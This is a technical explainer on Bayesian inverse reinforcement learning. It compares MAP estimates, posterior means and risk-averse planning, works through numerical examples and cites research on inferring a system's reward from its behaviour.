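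The posterior has a single peak when the data are comparisons, the reward is a weighted sum and the prior is normal. It may have several peaks in tasks with many steps, because changing the reward can change which policy is best, and the fit to the behaviour can get worse and then better again. Choi and Kim search for the MAP estimate by repeatedly moving uphill from a starting reward, so they may stop at a lower peak. They argue that this is usually good enough because such peaks tend to lie inside the reward optimality region and so reproduce the observed behaviour. That is less reassuring for an auditor than for someone who wants to copy the system, because the three candidate rewards in the loop example all reproduced the behaviour but disagreed about the new action.

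Even the highest peak may contain little of the probability, because it can be very narrow. Suppose a weight has a 90% chance of coming from a normal distribution around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a 10% chance of coming from one around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The narrow peak at 4 is more than twice as high as the broad one, so the MAP estimate is 4. This is why Ramachandran and Amir remark that the mode represents such posteriors poorly.

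One of Ramachandran and Amir's own priors, a Beta prior, is a more severe case. Its density is infinite at 0 and at R_max, the largest permitted reward. A Boltzmann likelihood is finite and positive everywhere, so multiplying by it cannot remove these peaks. With four states, all 16 ways of assigning 0 or R_max to the states have infinite posterior density, so the MAP rule does not give a unique answer. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the problem because they use the posterior mean.

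A posterior can also have a long ridge, where a change in one unknown offsets a change in another. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) infer a system's reward together with its beliefs about how its environment works. A system might go through a door because it highly values what is behind it, or because it overestimates its chance of getting there. They return a MAP estimate and say that their prior, which favours accurate beliefs, reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent".

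### The peak depends on the coordinates

Suppose an observer knows that a feature's weight w is positive, and the posterior density of w is exp(−w). The density is highest at the lower bound, so the MAP estimate is 0, which suggests that the feature plays no part in the system's objective.

A second observer has the same beliefs but records the logarithm of the weight, u = ln w, as analysts often do with positive quantities. Equal steps in u cover unequal ranges of w. To keep the probability of every range the same, the second observer has to multiply the density by dw/du, which is eᵘ:

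p(u) = exp(−eᵘ) × eᵘ

The logarithm of this is u − eᵘ, and its slope, 1 − eᵘ, is zero at u = 0, so the peak is at w = 1. The two observers assign the same probability to every range of weights, including a 37% chance that the weight is greater than 1. They still report different MAP estimates, only one of which is trivial.

Qiu and colleagues point out that a suitable change of coordinates can put the peak at any setting of a model's parameters. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) notes that the posterior mean also depends on the coordinates. In this example, averaging w gives 1, while averaging ln w and converting back gives about 0.56.

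*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) describes the problem as a subtle one that goes away when the analyst divides the possible values into meaningful steps and compares probabilities instead of densities. However, the choice of steps still matters. With steps of 0.5, the most probable range is 0 to 0.5, which has a 39% chance. With steps that double in width, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and so on, it is 0.5 to 1, at 24%.

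Other remedies change what the analyst maximises. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) describes one that divides the posterior density by the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how much information the data can contain about each parameter. This removes the dependence on coordinates, but it fails in the ten-pair example because the data contain no information about B, so the analyst would be dividing by zero.

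Qiu and colleagues tested searching for the most probable function instead of the most probable parameters. For a reward, this would mean comparing candidates by the scores they give to outputs. The result does not depend on how the analyst parameterizes the function, but it does depend on which inputs the analyst uses to compare functions. They found that this method can have trivial solutions of its own, with infinite density. In their experiments, ordinary MAP estimation was often about as accurate as their scalable approximation to the function-based method.

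### In many dimensions the peak is untypical

Bou and colleagues give a separate weight to each coordinate of a language model's internal representation of a text. In Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models they audited, the representation has 2,048 coordinates. A standard normal distribution over these weights peaks at zero, but hardly any of its probability is near zero. The squared length of a random draw is the sum of 2,048 squared weights, which average 1 each, so the length is about √2048, or 45. Roughly 95% of draws have a length between 43.9 and 46.6.

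*SunBURST* (2026) gives the formula for the probability of a draw at distance r from the centre in d dimensions:

p(r) ∝ r^(d−1) × exp(−r²/2)

The first factor reflects how much more space there is further out, and the second is the density, which is highest at the centre. At a distance of 45, the density is lower than at the centre by a factor of around 10⁴⁴⁵, but the extra space more than compensates.

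Behaviour updates the prior only in the directions that the recorded pairs cover. A hundred pairs can inform at most 100 independent combinations of the weights. In the other 1,948 directions the posterior matches the prior, and those directions alone give a typical draw a length of about 44.

Suppose two outputs differ by 1 in every feature. At the peak, where all the weights are zero, the system chooses between them at random. But under about nine in ten draws from the prior, it would choose one of them more than 99% of the time, though which one varies between draws.

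The posterior mean has the same weakness here, because the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution is also far from almost all of its draws (*Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, 2022). Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with a normal distribution, so the mean they report is also its peak. This mean can still be useful because, for any single pair of outputs, it favours the one that most of the distribution favours, but it does not show how strongly the plausible rewards disagree.

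### Is the mode, the prior or the data responsible?

Computing the posterior mean for the same examples helps to separate the causes of a bad MAP estimate. If the mean is sensible and the MAP estimate is not, the problem comes from using the peak of the posterior.

| Example | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, no mistakes allowed, standard normal prior | 0 at A, 0 at B | −0.56 at A, 0.56 at B |
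| Two consistent pairs, Laplace prior with λ = 1 | 0 on A | 1.05 on A |
| Ten pairs, weights limited to ±5 | 5 on A | 3.6 on A |
| Ten pairs, weights limited to ±10 | 10 on A | 6.3 on A |
| Ten pairs, standard normal prior | 0 on B | 0 on B |
| Ten pairs, no prior | No finite value on A | No finite value on A |

In the two-state world and the two-pair example, the collapse comes from using the mode as the estimate. The peak is at zero only because the prior density is highest there. Most of the probability is on rewards that favour what the system chose, so the mean favours it too.

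When the observer limits the weights to a fixed range, both estimates grow with the range the observer chose, though the mean stays away from the edge. With no limit and no prior, the total area under the likelihood curve is infinite, so there is no posterior to average. This happens because the record contains no choice against A that would show how large a weight is too large.

The estimate for B is zero because the pairs contain no information about B, which leaves the prior to determine the value. Using the mean instead of the mode would still give zero, and so would adding a thousand more pairs of the same kind. To find out whether the system's objective depends on length, the observer needs pairs in which the length varies.

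## How do methods average over many objectives, and what exactly is averaged?

The posterior means in the examples so far came from integrals over one or two unknowns. A task with 100 states has 100 unknown rewards, which is too many to integrate over directly. Methods therefore approximate the posterior, and they differ in how accurate they are and how much computation they need. They then average the rewards, the predicted behaviour or the value of a plan, and this choice can change the answer.

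### Sampling rewards with PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which wanders at random through the possible rewards and spends more time at the more probable ones. The rewards lie on a grid, where each point assigns a number to every state. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at a random grid point R and compute the optimal policy for it.
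2. Pick a neighbouring point R′ at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under R′. If another action would now do better in some state, update the policy.
4. Move to R′ with probability min{1, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D)}. Otherwise stay at R.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times, then average the points visited.

Step 4 always accepts a move to a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. It uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so P(D), which is hard to compute, cancels out. In the loop example, R1, R2 and R3 had posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A walk among them would accept every proposed move from R2 to R1, but only 0.35/0.40 = 87.5% of proposed moves from R1 to R2. In the long run, it would be at R1 40% of the time, at R2 35% and at R3 25%.

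Finding optimal policies takes the most computation, because each one requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this work by reusing the current policy. For a fixed policy, the value of each action is linear in the rewards, so the check in step 3 takes little computation. When the optimal policy does change, the new one is usually similar to the old one, so a few updates are enough to find it.

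With a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps the walk needs for a given accuracy grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires the largest permitted reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They say this is not really a restriction, because the analyst can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But if β stays the same, smaller rewards imply a system that acts more randomly, which changes the posterior. Raising β to compensate restores the original posterior, but their bound then grows exponentially with N and is no longer a useful guarantee, though the walk may still work well in practice.

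*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) adds that the repeated planning makes posteriors difficult to obtain for complex control tasks.

### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the quantity to maximise as

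E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ P(R))

The first term is high when q gives high probability to reward functions that explain the behaviour. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising the difference is equivalent to minimising KL(q ‖ P(R | D)), the divergence from q to the posterior, but doesn't require computing P(D).

In the version that Cai and colleagues adapt to language models, a neural network learns the action values and the distribution over rewards together, and a penalty keeps the two consistent. The analyst does not have to solve a new planning problem for each candidate reward, so the method takes roughly as much compute as one training run.

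The most common simplification, the mean-field approximation, treats the unknowns as independent of one another, which tends to understate their spread. Suppose an observer records 100 pairs in which one output has one more unit of both feature A and feature C, and the system picks that output 73 times. With standard normal priors, these choices put the sum of the two weights at about 0.97 but give little information about how that sum is divided between them. The next table gives the uncertainty about the weight on A, using a normal approximation to the posterior.

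| | Mean weight on A | Standard deviation | Chance that the weight on A is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.48 | 0.72 | 25% |
| Mean-field approximation | 0.48 | 0.22 | 1% |

There is a one in four chance that the system dislikes A and likes C enough to make up for it, but an auditor who used the mean-field approximation would be almost certain that it likes A.

This happens because the KL divergence, taken in this direction, penalises q heavily for covering values with almost no posterior probability, but only lightly for missing values that are plausible under the posterior. Here the posterior is a long, narrow ridge, along which a higher weight on A goes with a lower weight on C. A distribution with independent weights cannot follow the ridge, so it shrinks to fit within the ridge's width. In the earlier ten-pair example, where only A varied, the approximation would do no harm,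 because the weights on A and B are already independent in the posterior.

### Comparing several fitted rewards

An ensemble is easier to set up. The analyst fits the same reward model several times, usually from different random starting points or on different resamples of the data, and treats disagreement between the fitted models as a sign of uncertainty. Five fits take about five times as much computation as one.

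Disagreement between fits is only a rough substitute for the posterior spread. In the ten-pair example with a standard normal prior, the posterior has a single peak, so every fit ends at a weight of 1.63 on A and 0 on B wherever it starts. Resampling the pairs doesn't change this, because all ten are identical. The ensemble would show no disagreement about B, even though the data contain no information about it.

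One remedy is to pull each fit towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. The weights on B would then have the correct standard deviation of 1. The analyst has to add this spread deliberately, because the ordinary procedure does not produce it.

### Rewards, predictions and plans

Once the analyst has an approximate posterior, they can average several things. In the loop example, suppose an engineer adds actions that let the system stay permanently in s1, s2 or s3.

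Averaging the rewards puts s2 first, as before, with a mean of 4.5.

To average the predicted behaviour, the analyst works out what the system would do under each candidate objective and weights each prediction by that candidate's probability. If the system always takes the best action, it stays in s1 under R1, in s2 under R2 and in s3 under R3. The forecast is therefore a 40% chance of s1, 35% of s2 and 25% of s3.

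The last option is to average the value of a plan. A system that stays in one state earns that state's reward at every step, so the average value per step equals the mean reward, and s2 again ranks first. Someone choosing a plan on the system's behalf should therefore choose s2, although s1 is still the best prediction of the system's own choice.

The ten-pair example shows a similar gap. In a new pair, the first output has one more unit of A and three more units of B than the second. The MAP estimate puts no weight on B, so it predicts that the system will choose the first output with probability σ(1.63), or 0.84. Under the normal approximation to the posterior, the mean reward gives the same prediction, because a normal distribution's mean is also its peak.

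Averaging the prediction gives a different answer. The difference in reward between the two outputs is w_A + 3w_B. The posterior standard deviations are about 0.65 for w_A and 1 for w_B, so this difference has mean m = 1.63 and variance v = 0.65² + 3² × 1² ≈ 9.4. A standard approximation for the average of σ over a normal distribution is

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

which gives about 0.68. About 30% of the posterior probability is on reward functions that favour the second output. Because σ flattens out at both ends, very large differences in favour of the first output cannot fully offset the cases in which the system would prefer the second.

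For a pair like the original ten, the averaged prediction is 0.82, almost the same as the MAP prediction. The two predictions differ most when the new choice depends on something the earlier choices didn't test.

### Why a planner needs only one reward

In the loop example, the best plan on average was also the best plan for the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove in their Theorem 3 that this is always the case. The proof starts from the formula for state values behind Ng and Russell's condition, written here for any policy π with transition matrix P_π:

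V^π(R) = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

The matrix depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. Taking the average over the posterior therefore gives

E[V^π(R)] = (I − γP_π)⁻¹E[R]

The right-hand side is the value of π under the mean reward. The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the optimal policy for the mean reward.

The same policy minimises the expected loss compared with a planner who knows the true reward. That planner would achieve the optimal value V*(R), so the expected loss in a state is E[V*(R)] − E[V^π(R)]. The first term does not depend on π, so maximising the second minimises the loss.

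Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem more broadly, for any p-norm of the losses in different states. Their argument works for p = 1, which adds the losses up, but not if the planner cares about the largest loss in any state. For example, suppose there are two equally likely reward functions and two starting states, x and y.

| Starting state | Action | Loss under the first reward | Loss under the second reward |
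|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | 0 | 1 |
| x | b | 1.1 | 0 |
| y | c | 1 | 0 |
| y | d | 0 | 1.1 |

The optimal policy for the mean reward takes actions a and c, since each has the lower average loss in its state. Its largest loss is 1 under either reward function, for an average of 1. A policy that takes a and d has a largest loss of 0 under the first reward function and 1.1 under the second, for an average of 0.55. This average is lower because the policy's losses all occur under the second reward function.

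*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends the result for expected value to new environments and to plans that must stay within a budget. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applies the result. A designer writes a separate reward for each of several training environments, an algorithm infers a posterior over the reward the designer intended, and the robot plans with the posterior's mean.

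Someone who only wants to maximise expected value therefore needs just one reward function. For them, MAP estimation and averaging differ only in which reward function they use, and Theorem 3 supports using the posterior mean. But the theorem assumes that the planner commits to a plan without learning anything more about the reward, and that a good outcome under one candidate can offset a bad outcome under another.

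### Which error each answer minimises

The best summary of a posterior depends on which kind of error matters. For estimates of the reward itself, Ramachandran and Amir note that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, while the median minimises the expected absolute error. When the list of candidates is finite, the MAP estimate minimises the chance of naming the wrong one. With a continuous range, every exact answer has zero probability of being right, so the MAP estimate instead maximises the chance of being within a very small distance of the truth.

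A natural measure for forecasts is the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The averaged prediction minimises the expected loss. The table applies each measure to the loop example.

| Error to minimise | Best answer | Result in the loop example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the wrong candidate | MAP estimate | R1, with rewards of 10, 0 and 0 |
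| Squared error in each reward | Posterior mean | 4.0, 4.5 and 3.9 |
| Absolute error in each reward | Posterior median | 0, 4 and 4 |
| Logarithmic loss of a forecast | Averaged prediction | 40%, 35% and 25% |
| Value lost by a plan | Optimal plan for the mean reward | Stay in s2 |

The first three answers come from the same posterior but rank the states differently. The median even puts s1, the MAP estimate's favourite, last.

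### Planning for the bad cases

In the loop example, staying in s2 has the highest expected reward but a 40% chance of earning nothing. A cautious planner could instead choose its state at random, with a probability of about 41% for s1 and 29% each for s2 and s3. Its expected reward per step would then be about 4.1 under all three candidates. That is about 0.4 less on average than staying in s2, but it removes the risk of staying in a state that turns out to be worthless.

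No single reward function could make a planner prefer the random plan. Under any reward function, the best plan is to stay in whichever state has the highest reward. The random plan is optimal only if all three states tie, and then every other plan is optimal too. To hedge this way, a planner has to keep several candidate reward functions.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies this kind of caution to rewards that people write. A designer who tests a reward function in a training environment may overlook something that matters elsewhere, so the method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by their true goals. The written reward is therefore weak evidence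 of what the designer wants in situations that the training environment did not contain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map contains no lava, but the test map does. The designer's choice of reward for lava makes no difference in training, so the posterior for that reward stays close to the prior. If the prior is centred on zero, the mean reward for lava is also close to zero, and a robot that plans with the mean reward will cross lava whenever that shortens the route.

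A risk-averse planner avoids the lava because some plausible reward functions penalize it heavily. This worked even in tests where the designer provided no explicit feature for lava and the robot had to rely on raw observations.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways for the planner to measure risk: maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for each whole trajectory, and comparing each state's reward with that of some reference features. Without a reference point, a reward function could look like the worst case only because all its values are shifted down by a constant.

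Planning for the worst case alone can make a system too timid to be useful. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown and colleagues therefore choose the policy that maximises a blend of average and bad outcomes:

λ E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ρ(π, R)]

- ρ(π, R) is the expected return of policy π under the reward function R.
- CVaR_α is the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. With α = 0.95, this is the worst 5%.
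- λ is between 0 and 1, and sets how much weight the average gets.

At λ = 1, the second term disappears and the solution is the optimal policy for the mean reward, as in Theorem 3. At λ = 0, only the bad cases count. In the loop example with α = 0.95, staying in s2 has an average of 4.5 and a CVaR of 0, while the random plan scores about 4.1 on both. Staying in s2 therefore scores higher on the blend than the random plan only if λ is above about 0.92.

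Brown and colleagues show that a linear programme can find the best policy once the analyst has samples from the posterior. It solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, not counting the time needed to obtain the samples.

In one test, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Doing nothing usually has a low cost, but there is a small chance of a very high cost, which grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1, the optimal policy never replaces any parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it sometimes replaces them in the second and third of the machine's four stages, and always does in the last. Values of λ in between gave much better results in the bad cases and slightly worse results on average.

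In another test, a demonstrator crosses a grid using only white cells, which leaves the penalty for red cells unclear. The mean-reward policy takes a shortcut through red. If the planner measures performance relative to the demonstrator, the cautious policy avoids red completely at λ = 0, because red is where it could do much worse than the demonstrator did. If the planner measures the return alone, the cautious policy crosses one red cell, because white cells may carry a penalty too and the detour uses more of them. A cautious policy therefore does not always stay close to what the observed system did.

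*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces the linear programme with gradient-based training of the policy. It points out that Bayesian methods learn a distribution over rewards, but most then optimise a policy for only the mean or the MAP reward.

### Asking for the data that would help most

In the loop example, a planner that stays in s2 can expect 4.5 per step. If it could first find out which candidate is right, it could earn 10. The posterior spread shows where such information would be valuable, so an observer who can request new data can use the spread to decide what to ask for.

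In the ten-pair example, an eleventh pair of the same kind would leave the standard deviation for B at 1. A pair that differed only in B would reduce it to about 0.90 if the difference were one unit, and to about 0.66 if it were three. The MAP estimate alone gives no reason to prefer any of these pairs.

Reducing uncertainty everywhere can waste questions, however, because some of it has no effect on what the planner should do. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes an algorithm that asks only about states where a mistake could lose a lot of value. It finds the optimal policy for the MAP reward and samples other rewards from the posterior. For each state and each sampled reward, it computes how much value this policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward. It then takes a high percentile of these losses for each state,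 such as the 95th, and asks the demonstrator what to do in the state where that percentile is highest. It stops asking when the percentile is below a chosen threshold in every state.

One of the grids has cells of four colours with unknown rewards. An older method, which asks about the state where the correct action is most uncertain, asked its second question about a state next to a blue cell. But the robot could not avoid blue from that side of the grid, so knowing more about blue would not have helped. The risk-based method instead asked about a state next to a yellow cell.

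Another version shows the demonstrator a short trajectory and asks which parts were good and which were bad. In this version, the risk-based method learned less from each question than a method that maximises expected information gain. But the information-gain method took about 866 seconds to choose each question on a grid of 64 cells, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-based method.

In the risk-based approach, the robot acts on a point estimate, the MAP reward, and uses the posterior spread over other candidate rewards to judge when doing so is unsafe.

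### Keeping every reward that fits

Some researchers avoid the prior by keeping the whole feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the data. If the observed policy is optimal, this set is the reward optimality region. Kim and colleagues estimate it with linear programmes, which can also use other kinds of evidence to narrow the set. For example, a person's preference for one trajectory over another adds a linear inequality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to cases where no demonstrator behaves optimally.

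A feasible set has no probabilities, so there is nothing to average without a further assumption. The observer can still ask which answer would be least bad if the true reward turned out to be the most awkward member of the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formalise this as

choose x to minimise max L(r, x) over every r in the feasible set

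where x is the answer, which might be a number, a policy or a reward function, and L(r, x) is the loss from giving that answer if r is the true reward. The smallest achievable worst-case loss measures how much information the data lack for the task at hand, and Lazzati and Metelli call it the data's "uninformativeness".

They illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who cares about three kinds of item on a road. The task is to estimate how much more she values one driving policy than another from six pieces of evidence, such as demonstrations and comparisons. The true difference is 0.39. The rewards in the feasible set imply differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by up to 1.64.

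This approach also measures how much an ambiguity matters. Suppose one reward function gives 1 to a first action and 0 to a second, and another gives 0.9 to the first and 1 to the second. They disagree about which action is best, so the stricter test that Skalse and colleagues use would count the ambiguity as harmful, but a planner that takes the first action loses at most 0.1.

When the answer has to be a reward function, the most robust choice can lie outside the feasible set. If the set contained only two reward functions, their midpoint would minimise the largest possible distance to the true one, but it might not explain the behaviour.

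Worst-case methods avoid a prior but still need a limit on the size of the rewards. In their paper on generalising behaviour, Lazzati and Metelli point out that without a limit the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy, and that it is unclear what bias a given limit introduces. The calculation is also computationally hard in general. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the feasible set, which again requires deciding how much weight each reward should get.

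Lazzati and Metelli prove that a uniform prior, which gives all rewards equal weight, can favour some behaviours over others. For example, the earlier two-state world has four policies that always make the same choice in the same state: always going to A, always going to B, alternating, and staying put. If the prior is uniform over rewards for the two states, the first two policies each have a 50% chance of being optimal. Alternating and staying put are optimal only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which has zero probability.

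Their alternative is a prior over rewards for state-action pairs that gives these four policies equal weight. The mean over the feasible set then has a simple formula and requires no sampling. If the observed system behaves optimally and always takes the same action in a given state, the mean reward is, up to scale, 1 for the action it took in each state it visited and 0 for the other actions in that state. In their simulations, a planner using this reward in a new environment mostly repeated the recorded actions, even though the movement actions had the opposite effects there.

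## When does the average itself mislead?

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean can contradict the behaviour it was inferred from. The mean covers every reward function with nonzero posterior probability, including infinitely many that would make some other policy optimal, so the best policy for the mean reward may differ from what the system did. They give an example small enough to check by hand. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, repeats the objection.

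### A chain of five states

Five states, s1 to s5, are in a row. Action 1 moves the system one state to the right with probability 0.6 and one to the left with probability 0.4. Action 2 always takes it to s1. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true rewards are 0.1 at s1, 1 at s5 and 0 in between, so an optimal system takes action 1 in every state. The observer knows that the three middle rewards are 0 and must infer the other two, each between 0 and 1, from a record of the optimal action for every state.

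Choi and Kim report that the mean reward favours action 2 in s1 under normal priors centred on the true values, and in both s1 and s2 under a uniform prior. The MAP reward leads to the correct action in every state under both priors.

The size of the error follows from the value equations. Write x for the reward at s1 and y for the reward at s5, and assume that a move off either end leaves the system where it is. If the system takes action 1 everywhere, then

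V(s1) = x + 0.9 × (0.6 V(s2) + 0.4 V(s1))

and the other states have similar equations. Solving all five gives

V(s1) = 2.74x + 1.87y
V(s2) = 1.40x + 2.22y

In s1, action 2 keeps the system in place, while action 1 gives it a 60% chance of reaching s2. Action 1 is therefore at least as good only if V(s2) ≥ V(s1), which means x is at most about 0.26y.

Action 1 is optimal in s2 only if V(s3) ≥ V(s1). If the system kept taking action 1 in s1, this would hold until x reached 0.50y. But once x passes 0.26y, staying in s1 forever is better, and is worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x. This raises V(s1), so the best action in s2 changes at about 0.32y instead. The same method gives the other limits.

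| State | Largest x/y at which action 1 is still optimal |
|---|---|
| s1 | 0.26 |
| s2 | 0.32 |
| s3 | 0.40 |
| s4 and s5 | 0.60 |

A reward explains the whole policy only if x/y is at most 0.26. The true ratio is 0.1.

### How the mean leaves the region

Averaging rewards that fit the behaviour cannot produce this error. Ng and Russell's optimality conditions are linear inequalities, so if two rewards satisfy them, every weighted average of the two does too. The set of rewards that satisfy the conditions, called the reward optimality region, is therefore convex. It is also a cone, because multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves the inequalities. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) proves the same for environments with continuous states and actions.

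In the chain, an observer who started with a uniform prior and assumed the system makes no mistakes would spread the posterior evenly over the triangle where x ≤ 0.26y. The mean would be the triangle's centre, at x ≈ 0.09 and y ≈ 0.67, where x/y is about 0.13, well below the limit of 0.26.

The Boltzmann model also gives probability to rewards under which the system made a mistake. Under the true reward, action 1 is worth only 0.11 more than action 2 in s1, so with β = 1 the system would choose it there only 53% of the time, and seeing it once is weak evidence. With one recorded action per state, β = 1 and a uniform prior, the posterior mean, by numerical integration, is about x = 0.24 and y = 0.64. Their ratio is 0.38, which reverses the best action in s1 and s2 but not in s3, as Choi and Kim found. About half of the posterior probability is on rewards outside the region.

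A grid world in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows the same effect with penalties. The observed policy is optimal only if the penalty for shaded cells is at least 2.5 times the penalty for white ones. If the white penalty is 1, averaging shaded penalties of 3 and 5 gives 4, which still fits the policy, but averaging 3 and 0 gives 1.5, which is too low.

More evidence weakens the objection. If the system keeps taking the same actions, rewards under which those actions would be mistakes become less probable, and the mean moves into the region. Assuming the system is more reliable (a higher β) has a similar effect.

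### How much of the error comes from the prior?

The uniform prior in the chain favours returning to s1. It puts 70% of its probability on rewards that make it optimal to return to s1 from everywhere, and only 13% on rewards that make the observed policy optimal. Five observed actions are not enough to overcome a bias this large. The bias that Lazzati and Metelli found in uniform priors therefore also arises when the observer assumes noisy choices.

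The normal priors give the MAP estimate an advantage. Choi and Kim describe the prior mean as equal to the true reward, but this is no longer true once the observer rules out rewards below 0 and above 1. The prior still peaks at the true values of 0.1 and 1, so the MAP estimate starts from the correct answer. The posterior mean starts from the prior mean, which has moved to about 0.47 and 0.54, where action 2 is best in every state.

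The MAP estimate has no such help under the uniform prior. Lowering x or raising y always makes the record more probable, so the MAP estimate is the corner x = 0, y = 1, however short the record. This extreme estimate is close to the truth only because the true reward happens to lie near that corner. A narrow prior centred on equal rewards would keep the MAP estimate outside the region too.

The example proves that a posterior mean can contradict the record, but it can't show how often this happens.

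### A good plan can be a bad description

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem still holds in the chain. For a planner in s1 that knows only the posterior, staying there has an expected value of about 2.4, against 1.9 for taking action 1 everywhere. Planning with the mean reward therefore correctly favours staying. The planner has no way to know that, under the true reward, it would earn 1.0 by staying and 2.1 by moving right.

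An auditor, by contrast, wants to describe what the system seeks. The record shows that the system moves right from s1, so a reward that implies it should stay there is a poor description. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two tasks by first inferring a distribution over rewards and then choosing a policy that should perform well under the unknown reward, either on average or in the bad cases.

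The auditor could average only the rewards inside the optimality region. The region is convex, so their average would also fit the record. But this assumes that every recorded action was deliberate, and a single mistake by the system could exclude the true reward.

### Two doors and a compromise

Averaging can also mislead when every candidate goal fits the system's past behaviour perfectly. Suppose a system has only ever chosen between taking a middle door and staying in the corridor, which is worth nothing, and it always took the door. Two goals are equally likely.

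| | Left door | Middle door | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| First goal | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second goal | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mean reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Both goals explain the recorded choices, and so does their mean, because the set of rewards that explain those choices is convex. This guarantee doesn't extend to choices outside the record. When all three doors are open, the mean reward favours the middle door, while a system with either goal would go left or right.

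Choosing the middle door is a sound hedge for someone acting on the system's behalf, because it guarantees a reward of 0.6, while either side door is worth 0.5 on average. But the mean reward is a poor guide to what the system itself will do. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 5, it gives a 45% chance that the system takes the middle door, while averaging the two goals' predictions gives 12%. If one goal were slightly more probable than the other, the MAP estimate would predict the wrong side door almost half the time, but it would correctly predict that the system usually avoids the middle.

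*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a similar conflict. Alice tells her digital assistant that she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheaper ones. One reward function subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The next table shows the total points lost on each flight.

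| Flight | If she mainly values time | If she mainly values money | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 50 |

The $2 flight has the highest mean reward, though it is not the best option under either reward function. Unlike in the doors example, the compromise might be correct here, because Alice may care about both time and money. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want the distribution to include intermediate trade-offs, so that the assistant asks her before booking.

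Even if all those trade-offs are equally likely, some flights are more likely to be best than others. If the penalty per dollar could be anything from 1 to 9, and the two penalties always add up to 10, the $2 flight is best for 46% of the range, the shortest flight for 19% and the cheapest for 12.5%. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that looks for rewards compatible with behaviour between the two extremes, instead of interpolating between the reward weights.

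Averaging the parameters of a goal can be worse than averaging the rewards. Suppose a system wants to reach a certain point, but an observer can't tell whether that point is to the left or right of a wall. The average of the two possible locations could be inside the wall. A planner that maximised the average of the two rewards would not go there, because being inside the wall earns no reward under either goal.

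*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) warns of a related failure in driving. An aggressive driver and a timid one can both avoid an accident, but a policy learned from a mixture of their data is likely to fail because it tries to follow both. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) keeps the two rewards separate, and its simulations show that a single reward is not enough when the data come from two different rewards.

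### When large rewards dominate

A mean can also favour the wrong option because the candidate reward functions have different scales. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system's reward is 1 for option A and 0 for option B, and a 10% chance that it is 0 for A and 20 for B. The mean reward is 0.9 for A and 2 for B, so the mean ranks B first even though the system probably prefers A.

Whether this is an error depends on what the scale means. If β is unknown, the behaviour does not determine the reward's scale, so the 20 may reflect only the range the prior allows. Dividing each reward function by the difference between its highest and lowest values removes the problem, and the averages become 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

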